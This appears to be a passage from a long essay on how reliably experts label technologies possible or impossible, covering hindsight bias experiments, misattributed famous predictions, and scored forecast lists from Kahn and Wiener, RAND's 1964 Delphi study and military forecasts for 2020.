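Some countries have rejected or limited nuclear power. Italy gave it up after a referendum in 1987, and others stopped building reactors or made them very expensive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that, for some countries, such decisions lose tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. It also blames safety regulation for a tenfold rise in American construction costs, though other analysts put more of the blame on poor management and low productivity at the building sites. Until about 1970, the cost of reactors fell by a steady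 fraction with each doubling of capacity. Then orders fell, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and the savings stopped. Much of the knowledge needed to build reactors cheaply comes from building them, so a country that declines to build them doesn't gain it. This is a problem for the view that a technology needs only the right knowledge to succeed.

These cases are less clear than they appear. AI Impacts itself says that the main reason for doubt is who would have collected the gains. Trillions of dollars spread over the whole world gave no one in particular enough incentive to act, and the group estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year from geoengineering. Geoengineering may also be less valuable than the estimates suggest. Gruener (2026), who wants more research, writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that six decades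 of papers have not settled whether the world could ever use it responsibly. Molecular manufacturing might be another case. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology as a plausible example that the group has not investigated. If people did hold back from developing it, the absence of an assembler is weaker evidence against Drexler.

### Can people refuse for ever?

Defenders of the conjecture can point out that nuclear power is no counterexample, since humanity has the capability and France gets most of its electricity from it. Refusals tend to be local and can end. In 2025, for example, Italy's government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back. Attitudes to geoengineering are changing too. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day meeting in Reykjavik that drew more than 250 people in October, a few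 years after hundreds of researchers signed a call to end public funding for the field. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out a phase of small outdoor experiments that would last four to eight years and cost $70 to $150 million.

Deutsch has a simpler defence, since he never said that people would do everything they could. In *Constructor Theory* he writes that most transformations happen only if people create the necessary knowledge, including moral knowledge, and then stick with the plan to use it. His view is consistent with everyone wisely declining a technology for ever. So his dichotomy, even if correct, gives no reason to expect that any particular technology will exist.

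Bostrom does need refusals to end, and time seems to be on his side. If there is a 10% chance in each decade that somebody somewhere breaks ranks, a refusal has a 35% chance of lasting a century and only a 0.5% chance of lasting five. But this assumes that the chance stays the same. If it halves every decade, starting from 10%, the probability that nobody ever builds the technology is

$0.9\times0.95\times0.975\times\cdots\approx0.81$

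The chance could well shrink like this if a better alternative came along or the need went away. If the world stopped burning fossil fuels and cooled by other means, for example, few governments would want to pay for a sunshade. A defender of the conjecture could then say that geoengineering was no longer an important capability.

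## How does hindsight distort the record of past forecasts?

Because of hindsight bias, people adjust their memories of their own predictions to fit the outcome without noticing. A defender of Bostrom's conjecture would make a similar adjustment by deciding afterwards that geoengineering was never an important capability. The evidence for how well the labels "possible" and "impossible" have worked comes partly from memories and histories that this bias has shaped.

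### The founding experiments

In 1814 the British in India went to war with the Gurkhas of Nepal. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff used this war in an experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), because his students in Israel were unlikely to know who had won. They read an account of about 150 words, which described how the Gurkhas numbered only some 12,000 but fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the British suffered from the climate and their officers learned caution only after serious defeats.

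One group then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with one added sentence, which presented a different outcome to each group as the true one. Three of these endings were false, since the British won.

| Outcome | Average estimate from readers given no ending | Average estimate from readers given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
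| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which gave him 24 comparisons like those in the table. In all 24, readers gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The report of an outcome roughly doubled its odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) in readers' estimates, and the effect on the odds was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely.

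Readers' beliefs about who won also affected which facts they thought important. Those who believed the British had won rated the importance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Knowing the outcome can sway historians of technology in the same way. In 1903, Simon Newcomb could consider the success of Langley's model aeroplane and Lilienthal's glides, but also Lilienthal's death and the wreck of Langley's full-sized machine. The successes now look like the evidence he should have heeded, but his mistake was probably harder to see at the time.

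Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may sensibly conclude that mountain fighters do better against regular armies than expected. Fischhoff therefore asked new readers to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and their estimates still rose by 9.2 points on average. He asked others to guess the answers of students who had not known the ending, and those guesses rose by 8.7 points. Readers could not set the outcome aside, and they assumed that other people would have seen it coming too, so an expert who failed to foresee it looks foolish.

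Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested people's memory of their own forecasts in 1972, when President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974; published in a journal in 1975). They asked students to write down the probability of 15 possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao or agreeing to a joint space programme with the Soviets. Weeks or months later, without warning, they asked the students to recall their figures and then say which events had happened.

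About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they really had, which could easily be chance.

The students also reported that 10% of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen. Yet hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. If they had relied on memory to check their judgments of what was impossible, they would have found very few mistakes.

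### How large is the effect?

Psychologists usually measure hindsight bias by $d$, the difference between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who don't, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a $d$ of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.39 means that a person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than one who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

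That is a modest effect, and it may be even smaller for technology. Guilbault and colleagues found a larger bias for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might change the decisions of from none to about a quarter of people, depending on the task.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reran his second experiment with 890 people and found an effect size of $d$ = 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, reran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, $d$ was only 0.12. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists another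 failed attempt from 2024. Both unsuccessful teams were also looking for a link with depressive symptoms, so they may have used similar materials.

Hindsight bias is very probably real, because the successful replication was larger and dozens of experiments of other kinds also support it. But only 12 of the 95 studies Guilbault and colleagues included were unpublished, and researchers who find no effect often don't publish, so the averages may be somewhat too high.

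*Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* (Groß, Kreis and colleagues, 2023) argues that hindsight bias is a by-product of learning. In its experiments, people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned the true values only for other objects of the same kind. They also got better at estimating new objects. People seem to retain what they have learned and use it when they reconstruct their old guesses.

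*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews evidence that the bias grows when people can find a simple causal explanation for an outcome. Even a surprising outcome looks predictable once somebody explains it. Popular histories of invention supply such explanations because they follow the people whose ideas worked and leave out most of the rest.

Hindsight may also distort people's memory of when they changed their minds. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched or read about a sequence of events and repeatedly rated how likely a certain ending was. Afterwards they remembered the pattern of their rising confidence quite well, but placed each rise earlier than it had occurred. The sequence lasted less than a minute, so we can only guess that the same happens over decades. If it does, an engineer who came to believe in jet engines in 1941 might sincerely remember believing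 in them since 1938.

### Research results, patents and experts

Scientists often hear that their results were obvious. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, asked whether people who say this could have predicted the results. They described experiments to two groups. One group learned the first result, while the other only considered what it might be. The first group was more confident that further trials would repeat the result. Chen and colleagues replicated this finding with 608 people and an effect size of $d = 0.40$.

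That kind of confidence matters for new technology, where a first success is often the only evidence. Someone who sees a video of a half-floating flake of LK-99 may find it easy to think of reasons why the material should superconduct, and then expect the next laboratory to confirm that it does.

Patent law depends on judging what was foreseeable. In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before it was invented or, since 2013, generally before the date of the application. Judges and jurors usually decide this years later, when they have already seen the invention. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) presented mock jurors with fictitious inventions. Those who had been told the inventor's solution were much more likely to say that a solution would have been obvious than those who had not. Mandel found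 that hindsight distorted these decisions more than it distorts other legal judgments.

Experts also misremember their own forecasts. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union how likely the Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he asked them what they had said. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the specialists remembered figures that were 31 percentage points too high on average. One who had said 20% remembered saying 70%.

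It is unclear whether expertise protects against hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs note that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 one, which defined experts more strictly, found no relation. They think the effect of expertise depends on feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, while political experts wait longer and can argue about what happened. People who forecast fusion power or assemblers may wait for decades, and the bias tends to grow with time.

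People also remember overly hopeful forecasts as less hopeful than they were. Scribbr's *What Is Hindsight Bias?* summarises a survey of 705 entrepreneurs whose start-ups failed. Before the failure, 77.3% had believed that their business would succeed, but afterwards only 58% said that they had believed it. Forecasters who wrongly called something impossible, or wrongly expected it to succeed, are therefore likely to forget how firm they were, so both kinds of forecast look more accurate in memory than they were.

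### Famous blunders

Collections of bad predictions make experts look worse than they were. In a hypothetical example, experts dismissed 10,000 proposed technologies and were right about 9,900 of them. An author collecting their mistakes would still have 100 to choose from, enough for a book. If the experts had been right only half the time, the author would have had 5,000, but the book would have looked much the same.

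Nobody has much reason to reprint the other 9,900 forecasts. An engineer who told an inventor in 1890 that a particular flapping machine would not leave the ground was probably right, but no record of the forecast remains. Readers remember the Paris Academy's refusal to examine perpetual motion machines because it covered every such machine.

Some of the best-known quotations of failed forecasts are also false or poorly sourced. Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, supposedly declared in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". ANZ bluenotes (2017), a bank's online magazine, notes that there is no evidence he said or believed it. The British humour magazine *Punch* printed almost the same words that year as a joke. An older source may be Henry Ellsworth, an earlier commissioner, who marvelled in 1843 at how much people were inventing and wrote that the pace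 seemed to foretell a time "when human improvement must end".

After dismissing the Duell quotation, the ANZ article repeats two other famous lines without sources. According to one, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Nobody has found this remark in his speeches or papers. It may be a garbled version of something his son, Thomas Watson Jr., told IBM's shareholders in 1953. IBM's salesmen had shown the plans for one machine to about twenty possible customers, expecting five orders, and had come back with 18. If that is the origin, a sales forecast for one machine that was too low by a factor of three or four has been retold as a failure to imagine the computer industry.

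The other line is Lord Kelvin's supposed statement of 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. No source from that year is known for the exact words, but they are close to what he thought. In December 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". In 1902 he told an American newspaper that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success. Kelvin was therefore among the experts who were wrong about flight, but his documented remarks are about whether aeroplanes would be useful, and he didn't say in either that they were physically impossible.

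(Writers on hindsight make sourcing mistakes too. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, who ran the one about Nixon. A reader who searched their paper for Gurkhas found none.)

### Do a few spectacular misses prove anything?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses three cases to argue that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are not reliable enough to bet lives on. Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine", Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky had used the same cases in a 2017 essay arguing that experts may get no clear warning before someone builds an AI as capable as a human.

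Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude but thinks these cases support it less well than they suggest. Ord writes that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's speech. Ord's footnote adds that the date is disputed and that the speech had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way. Aird thinks this makes the timing less of a coincidence, and so Rutherford's error less surprising. The footnote also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford was deliberately playing down a possible weapon, in which case the speech would be weak evidence of what he believed.

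Aird also notes that Fermi, who put his "remote possibility" at ten per cent, may have been perfectly calibrated.

The evidence about Wright is weaker still. It comes from a speech he gave in Paris in 1908, in which he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the story, misremembered it, or spoken in a moment of frustration without meaning it as a forecast. In Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, the figure is a thousand years instead of fifty. Ordinary hindsight bias is unlikely to explain the story, because it would have made Wright remember expecting to succeed. But an inventor describing his early doubts to an audience has an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

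Aird's broader objection is about sampling. Ord and Yudkowsky presumably chose cases that illustrated their point. If so, he argues, they would be almost as likely to find a few if experts are right about technology 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time, so the cases are little evidence for either rate over the other.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that Rutherford's influence on Szilard makes the case stronger, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would help bring about its own refutation. Aird partly accepted this. Another said that if experts call a ten per cent chance "remote", they will mislead listeners whether or not they are calibrated. This reader added that Fermi's figure still shows how little anyone knew, since Fermi thought a chain reaction probably would not work only four years before he ran the first reactor.

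Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, made the best reply to the sampling objection. He argued that hand-picked cases can be informative if they come from a small set. If history contains only about 100 technologies as important as aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, and those two took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies do so. This is a minimum because nobody has checked the other 98. It also measures how often important technologies surprised people, not how often experts were wrong when they dismissed a technology. Even a 2% chance of such a surprise can still be worth preparing for, because these technologies are so important.

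Both sides can be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Rutherford is probably a case of a leading expert dismissing a technology shortly before someone found the way to it, and one good example is enough to show that this can happen. But a handful of examples can't show how often it happens. The cases are also a poor test of the label "impossible", because Fermi gave a probability and Wright gave a date, and only Rutherford came close to saying that something could not be done.

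### What helps

Telling people about hindsight bias does not eliminate it. *I knew it all along* reports that when Fischhoff explained the bias to people in 1977 and asked them to avoid it, they showed it anyway. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, although helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might. Mandel's mock jurors were no less biased when their instructions explicitly warned them.

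One form of warning reduced hindsight bias in experiments with a commercial lawsuit, according to *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), a post on a patent law blog. Mock jurors showed much less bias after the defence lawyer told them the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", people who know what the team should have done once the game is over. The same approach failed when the question was whether an invention had been obvious.

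Thinking about how things might have gone otherwise seems to work better. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Two or three alternatives are enough, and people who struggle to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

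The evidence for this method is mixed. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller on average in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Their average combines every method, though, so useless methods may mask a useful one. A historian can try this method with little effort, for instance by writing down how the search for a fissionable element might have gone if uranium had not released spare neutrons.

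A surer protection is to record forecasts in advance, so that people can look up the original figures. Making a forecast does not by itself protect anyone's memory of it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before Nixon's trips what they would have said. Their answers were about as biased as those of students trying to recall forecasts they had made.

A useful record of forecasts should give a probability, a date and a definition of success for each one. It also has to include every forecast that someone made, including the dull, correct ones, or people will again find only the blunders. Researchers have scored several such records.

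Patent courts have no earlier forecast to consult, but they can keep the solution from jurors or look for old evidence. Mandel prefers the first option, in which jurors would decide whether a solution was obvious before learning what the inventor had done, as the uninformed group in his experiment did. This is awkward in practice because jurors can infer from the trial that somebody solved the problem.

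Courts have made more use of old evidence. In 1966 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Adams*, about a battery that Bert Adams had invented by 1941. It had one electrode of magnesium and one of cuprous chloride, and it could be stored dry and started by adding water. When Adams offered it to the government early in World War II, Army scientists did not believe it would work. They later changed their minds, and the government had the batteries made without telling him. After he found out and sued, the government's lawyers argued that the invention had been obvious because every part was already known.

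The Court upheld the patent. Batteries with some of the same features had known drawbacks that would have discouraged anyone from trying the combination, and the justices added that "noted experts expressed disbelief in it" at the time. The government could not easily argue that any competent person would have thought of a device that its own scientists had considered unworkable.

Disbelief recorded at the time is useful evidence because hindsight cannot alter a document from 1942. People still disagree about how much weight courts should give such safeguards. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court relaxed a test that a lower court had designed largely to combat hindsight. The test required anyone challenging a patent to show that something would have led people to combine the known parts. Mandel complained in *Another Missed Opportunity* that the justices acknowledged the problem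 of hindsight without taking it seriously.

The rule in *Adams* also applies only to inventions that work. It would not have helped the Army's scientists in 1942, because experts disbelieve in many devices, most of which never work.

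## What do scored forecasts show about labels given in advance?

The Army scientists' disbelief in Adams's battery is on record only because he sued. But researchers have scored every item in a handful of lists of technology forecasts. The share scored as correct ranges from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from the scoring rules.

### Kahn and Wiener's three lists

In 1967 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. They listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century, 25 as less likely, and ten as far-out possibilities, such as antigravity and interstellar travel. Because they graded their claims, a reader can check how many came true and whether those rated more likely came true more often.

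In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each of the 100 forecasts on the list as "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts averaged "Okay" or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at an American grant-making foundation, reviewed these results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). The forecasts with the best grades were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and a wide range of uses for lasers. Those with the worst grades were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

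None of the four worst forecasts required breaking a law of nature. Hibernation is physically possible, since bears do it for months. Engineers knew that nuclear digging worked, because a test in Nevada in 1962, five years before the book appeared, had made a crater about 100 metres deep. But it spread fallout, and few people wanted it nearby.

It is unclear how many of the 100 items Kahn and Wiener expected to come true. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion giving it a "great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 successes. It could also mean that they thought 90 to 95 of the items each had a good chance, say 65 to 90%, in which case they expected about 60 to 85 successes.

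Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because they called the 25 items on their second list "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the first list was likelier than every item on the second, each must have had a probability above 83%. They were overconfident on either reading, and badly so on the first. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of the answer to a general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80% of the time.

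The programmer Leonard Richardson has marked all three lists informally.

| List | Items | Came true by 2000 | Partly came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 100 | 27 | 21 |
| Less likely | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Far-out | 10 | 0 | 0 |

His score for the first list is 27% if partial successes count for nothing, 37.5% if they count for half and 48% if they count in full. Albright's 45% is near the top of that range, so the two assessments agree fairly well, and the score depends more on how partial successes are counted than on who assesses the forecasts.

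The ranking was right. If items on the second list had really been as likely as those on the first, at 27% each, the chance of no full success among 25 would have been

$0.73^{25}\approx0.0004$

Kahn and Wiener's confidence was wrong for the second list as well as the first. Even at the bottom of their range, 17% each, about four of the 25 items should have come true, and the chance that none would is about 1%. The third list is too short to show much, because ten items with a 25% chance each would all fail about 6% of the time. The 1% and 6% figures treat the items as independent, which is not quite true.

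Across the three lists, 27 of 135 items (20%) came true. The rate was 27% for items on the first list and zero or close to it for items on the other two. As in the invented example of 1,000 proposals, a negative label was more informative than a positive one.

Several items on Kahn and Wiener's second list have progressed since 2000. The first was "true" artificial intelligence. Whether the AI systems that settled the questions about 3-SAT and matrix multiplication count as "true" AI is a matter of taste, but the item is no longer a plain failure. Another was a direct connection between brain and computer to increase mental capacity. Brain implants now let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they restore abilities rather than add to them. The list also included "almost complete control of marginal changes in heredity", and regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment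 in 2023, for inherited blood disorders. In 2017 doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, a step towards nurturing foetuses in a laboratory. Driverless taxis do part of what automated highways were meant to do. Room-temperature superconductors, suspended animation and extrasensory perception are about where they were in 2000.

So "less likely by 2000" was a good label for artificial intelligence, but anyone who dropped the date and kept calling it "unlikely" would have been misled. The cheapest electricity on the second list has not arrived either. Kahn and Wiener imagined a price of 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 0.3 cents in today's money, but the lowest contract prices for solar power in the sunniest countries are around one cent.

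### "Never" in RAND's forecasts of 1964

Three years before Kahn and Wiener, the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, asked experts for dates. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes how 82 people, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, answered four rounds of questionnaires, about two months apart, on science, automation, space, weapons, population and war. The method, called Delphi, keeps the experts apart so that nobody can sway the others by rank or eloquence. After each round, the whole panel receives a summary of the answers, with some of the dissenters' reasons, and everyone may revise.

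The experts gave the year by which they thought each technology had an even chance of existing, and they could answer "never". The table shows the median answer and the range that contained the middle half of the answers.

| Technology | Median | Middle half | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | In service by 1969 |
| New synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | In use during the 1970s |
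| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet |
| Commercial transport by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Not yet |
| Brain linked to a computer to extend intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (science panel) | 1985–2600, 1990–never | Implants for patients only |
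| Education by recording information on the brain | 2600 | 1997–never | Not in people |
| A military force on the Moon | Never | 1999–never | None |

The "never" forecasts have held so far. The space panel's median answer was "never" for a military force on the Moon and for a fleet of warships orbiting the Sun. Gordon and Helmer listed technologies in order of their median dates, so the other four at the bottom of the space list seem to have had the same answer. Those were sweeping away the Earth's radiation belts, driving spacecraft with nuclear explosions, pushing them with a laser on the Moon, and immunising people against radiation with pills or other means. Nobody has done any of the six, but sixty years is a short test, and a forecast of "never" can still fail at any time.

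The answers had little to do with physics. A garrison on the Moon needs only larger rockets and a reason to go. Control of gravity got a median date in the twenty-first century, though nobody knew of a mechanism for it then or knows of one now, and Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the panel had not rejected it outright. The weapons panel started with 58 proposals and dropped 26 because a majority thought them infeasible or not worth having. Those 26 were the panel's firmest rejections, and its published chart of dates omits them.

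The panels did badly on the dates they were fairly sure of. Some also gave a year by which they were 90% confident a development would happen, and on average it was 1.8 times as far ahead as the even-chance year. The even-chance date for fusion power was 22 years ahead, so its 90% date would be 40 years ahead, or about 2004. The same calculation gives about 2011 for weather control and about 2018 for general immunisation. All three years have passed without the predicted development. I would not compute an error rate from three items picked from the middle of a table, and the factor of 1.8 is only an average, but misses at 90% confidence should be rare.

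Agreement among the experts was not a sign of accuracy. Across four of the panels, repeated questioning cut the typical range of answers to five-eighths of its original width. One panel estimated when a machine would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. In an early round, at least a quarter of its members answered "never". By the last round, after Gordon and Helmer had clarified the wording, the median was 1990 and half the answers fell between 1984 and 2000. Machines that could read and answer such questions in ordinary English arrived about thirty years after that median.

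The automation panel also expected robots to be widely used for refuse collection and housework before people received newspapers electronically at home, but electronic newspapers arrived long before such robots. Space was the other major disappointment. Gordon and Helmer expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people landing on Mars by 2000.

RAND's own review was more favorable. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) credits the panels with correctly predicting artificial organs, oral contraceptives, automatic translation and the loss of some jobs to robots. The list is fair, though the contraceptive pill had been on sale in America since 1960.

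### Military forecasts for 2020

Forecasts of military technology have the highest scores of any long-range forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists each scored only the statements in fields they knew.

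A statement counted as true if, anywhere in the world, the system was on sale, was in use, even experimentally, or had reached technology readiness level 8. This is the second-highest level on a nine-level scale that runs from a basic principle observed to a system proven in use. At level 8, engineers have built the actual system and it has passed its tests. Partly correct statements could earn a fraction of a mark, and the average mark was 0.76.

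| Kind of technology | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Weapons aimed at visible targets | 0.50 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Weapons aimed at unseen targets | 0.75 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Sensors and information gathering | 0.95 |

The 43 statements in the first four rows averaged 0.65, and the 38 about information averaged 0.87. A gap this large is unlikely to have arisen by chance. Albright had found the same split in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right and fewer than half were right in every other field.

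Almost all of the 81 statements are predictions that something will exist. Five are predictions that something will not, all from a book published in 2000 by Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution. These five are the closest in the collection to the label "impossible", although O'Hanlon was judging feasibility by 2020 and discussed his uncertainties at length. Kott and Perconti's rules can be applied to each one separately.

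- *No laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft.* Wrong. China had a truck-mounted laser for sale by 2017, and the US Air Force was trying out a buggy-mounted one against drones by 2020.
- *No electromagnetic guns on ground vehicles or aircraft.* Right. The American gun never left the test range, and the Navy stopped funding it in 2021.
- *No battery-driven battlefield vehicles.* Right for vehicles with a crew, wrong if small bomb-disposal robots count.
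- *Tanks no lighter than in the 1990s.* Largely right. The American Abrams gained several tons, though Japan built a tank lighter than its predecessor.
- *Networks unable to distribute imagery on the battlefield.* Wrong, and by a wide margin. American soldiers were watching live video from drones on portable screens within a few years of the book.

Two right, two wrong and one that depends on the reading is a poor result beside 0.76, but five forecasts by one author cannot support a rate. The clearest failure is the one about information. (The novelist in the collection had predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, so one of the two writers was bound to be right about that.)

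### Why one study gives 14% and another 76%

In a 2013 study of technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39% of shorter-range ones. Kott and Perconti found a figure of 76% for forecasts of twenty years or more. Taken at face value, the first result means that long-range forecasting is nearly worthless, and the second means that it works well.

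The two teams scored forecasts by different rules. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by 2020. Fye's team required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. O'Hanlon's book contained the forecast that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. American forces were doing so by the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so the forecast succeeds under the first rule. If it is read as a prediction for the year 2020, it fails under the second because it came true too early.

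The choice of scoring rule can greatly change a forecast's score. In an invented example, forecasters in 2000 name 100 technologies for 2020. Of these, 62 exist before 2014, eight arrive between 2014 and 2020, six arrive between 2021 and 2026, and 24 come later or never. The first rule counts the 70 that exist by 2020 and gives 70%, while the second counts only the 14 that arrive between 2014 and 2026 and gives 14%.

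This does not explain everything. The forecasts themselves differed, and Fye's rule allows a larger error in years as the horizon grows, so a narrowing window did not cause the drop from 38% to 14%. Dates do seem to get harder to predict further ahead, as the record of fusion power suggests. But the low figure mostly reflects errors about when a technology will arrive, so it should not discourage someone who only wants to know whether it will.

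The same set of marks can give different success rates, depending on what counts as success. Of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, 73% earned more than half a mark and 81% earned at least half. Kott and Perconti also counted 89% as pointing to a direction in which research was still active and making progress. Fusion would pass that test, which a technology can pass forever without working.

The figure of 0.76 may also overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti ran the Army's research laboratory, all ten markers worked for the Army, and the two were looking for evidence that such forecasts help to manage research. They turned statements like "possible, if enough progress is made" into "will be available", which may have lowered the score, but they also left out anything too vague to judge. Some of the forecasts were also very easy. One from 1991 was that unmanned aircraft would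 serve as scouts, which they had already done in the Gulf War that winter. Another from 2000 was that an unmanned aircraft would carry a laser to mark targets, though an American Predator had already been fitted with one during the Kosovo war of 1999.

Fewer studies include forecasts that something will not happen. In one, a 1981 panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and expected nine to occur and nine not to. Thirty years later, Parente and Anderson-Parente judged 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) correct. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

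### Why did physical technologies do worse?

Albright thought that forecasters did well on computers and communication because those technologies were already on steady trends in 1967. Performance was rising and cost was falling every year. Forecasters could get roughly the right answer by extending those trends, but they had no trend to extend for hibernation.

The engineer J. Storrs Hall offers a different explanation in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He compared what science-fiction writers and futurists of the mid-twentieth century had expected with what people got, and found that the predictions that failed were mostly those that needed a lot of energy. Americans' use of energy per person had been growing for generations, and the forecasters assumed, often without saying so, that it would go on growing. It levelled off in the 1970s. At 2% a year, half a century of further growth would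 have multiplied it by

$1.02^{50}\approx2.7$

Flying cars, supersonic airliners, Moon bases and rocket travel all depended on the extra energy, while telephones and computers needed little of it. Hall blames the change largely on regulation and on hostility to energy use, above all to nuclear power.

A 1967 forecast shows how much energy people had been counting on. The forecast was that installed power in the European Economic Community, evidently meaning nuclear power, would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The six countries that then made up the Community reached about 90,000.

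Hall's account also fits the scores for military forecasts, since the worst category contained the laser and electromagnetic weapons, which need large bursts of electricity from a vehicle or aircraft. It fits medicine badly, because hibernation, general immunisation and drugs to raise intelligence need hardly any energy, yet they failed as thoroughly as the Moon base. The cause could also run the other way, and people's energy use may have levelled off partly because nobody managed to build flying cars worth buying.

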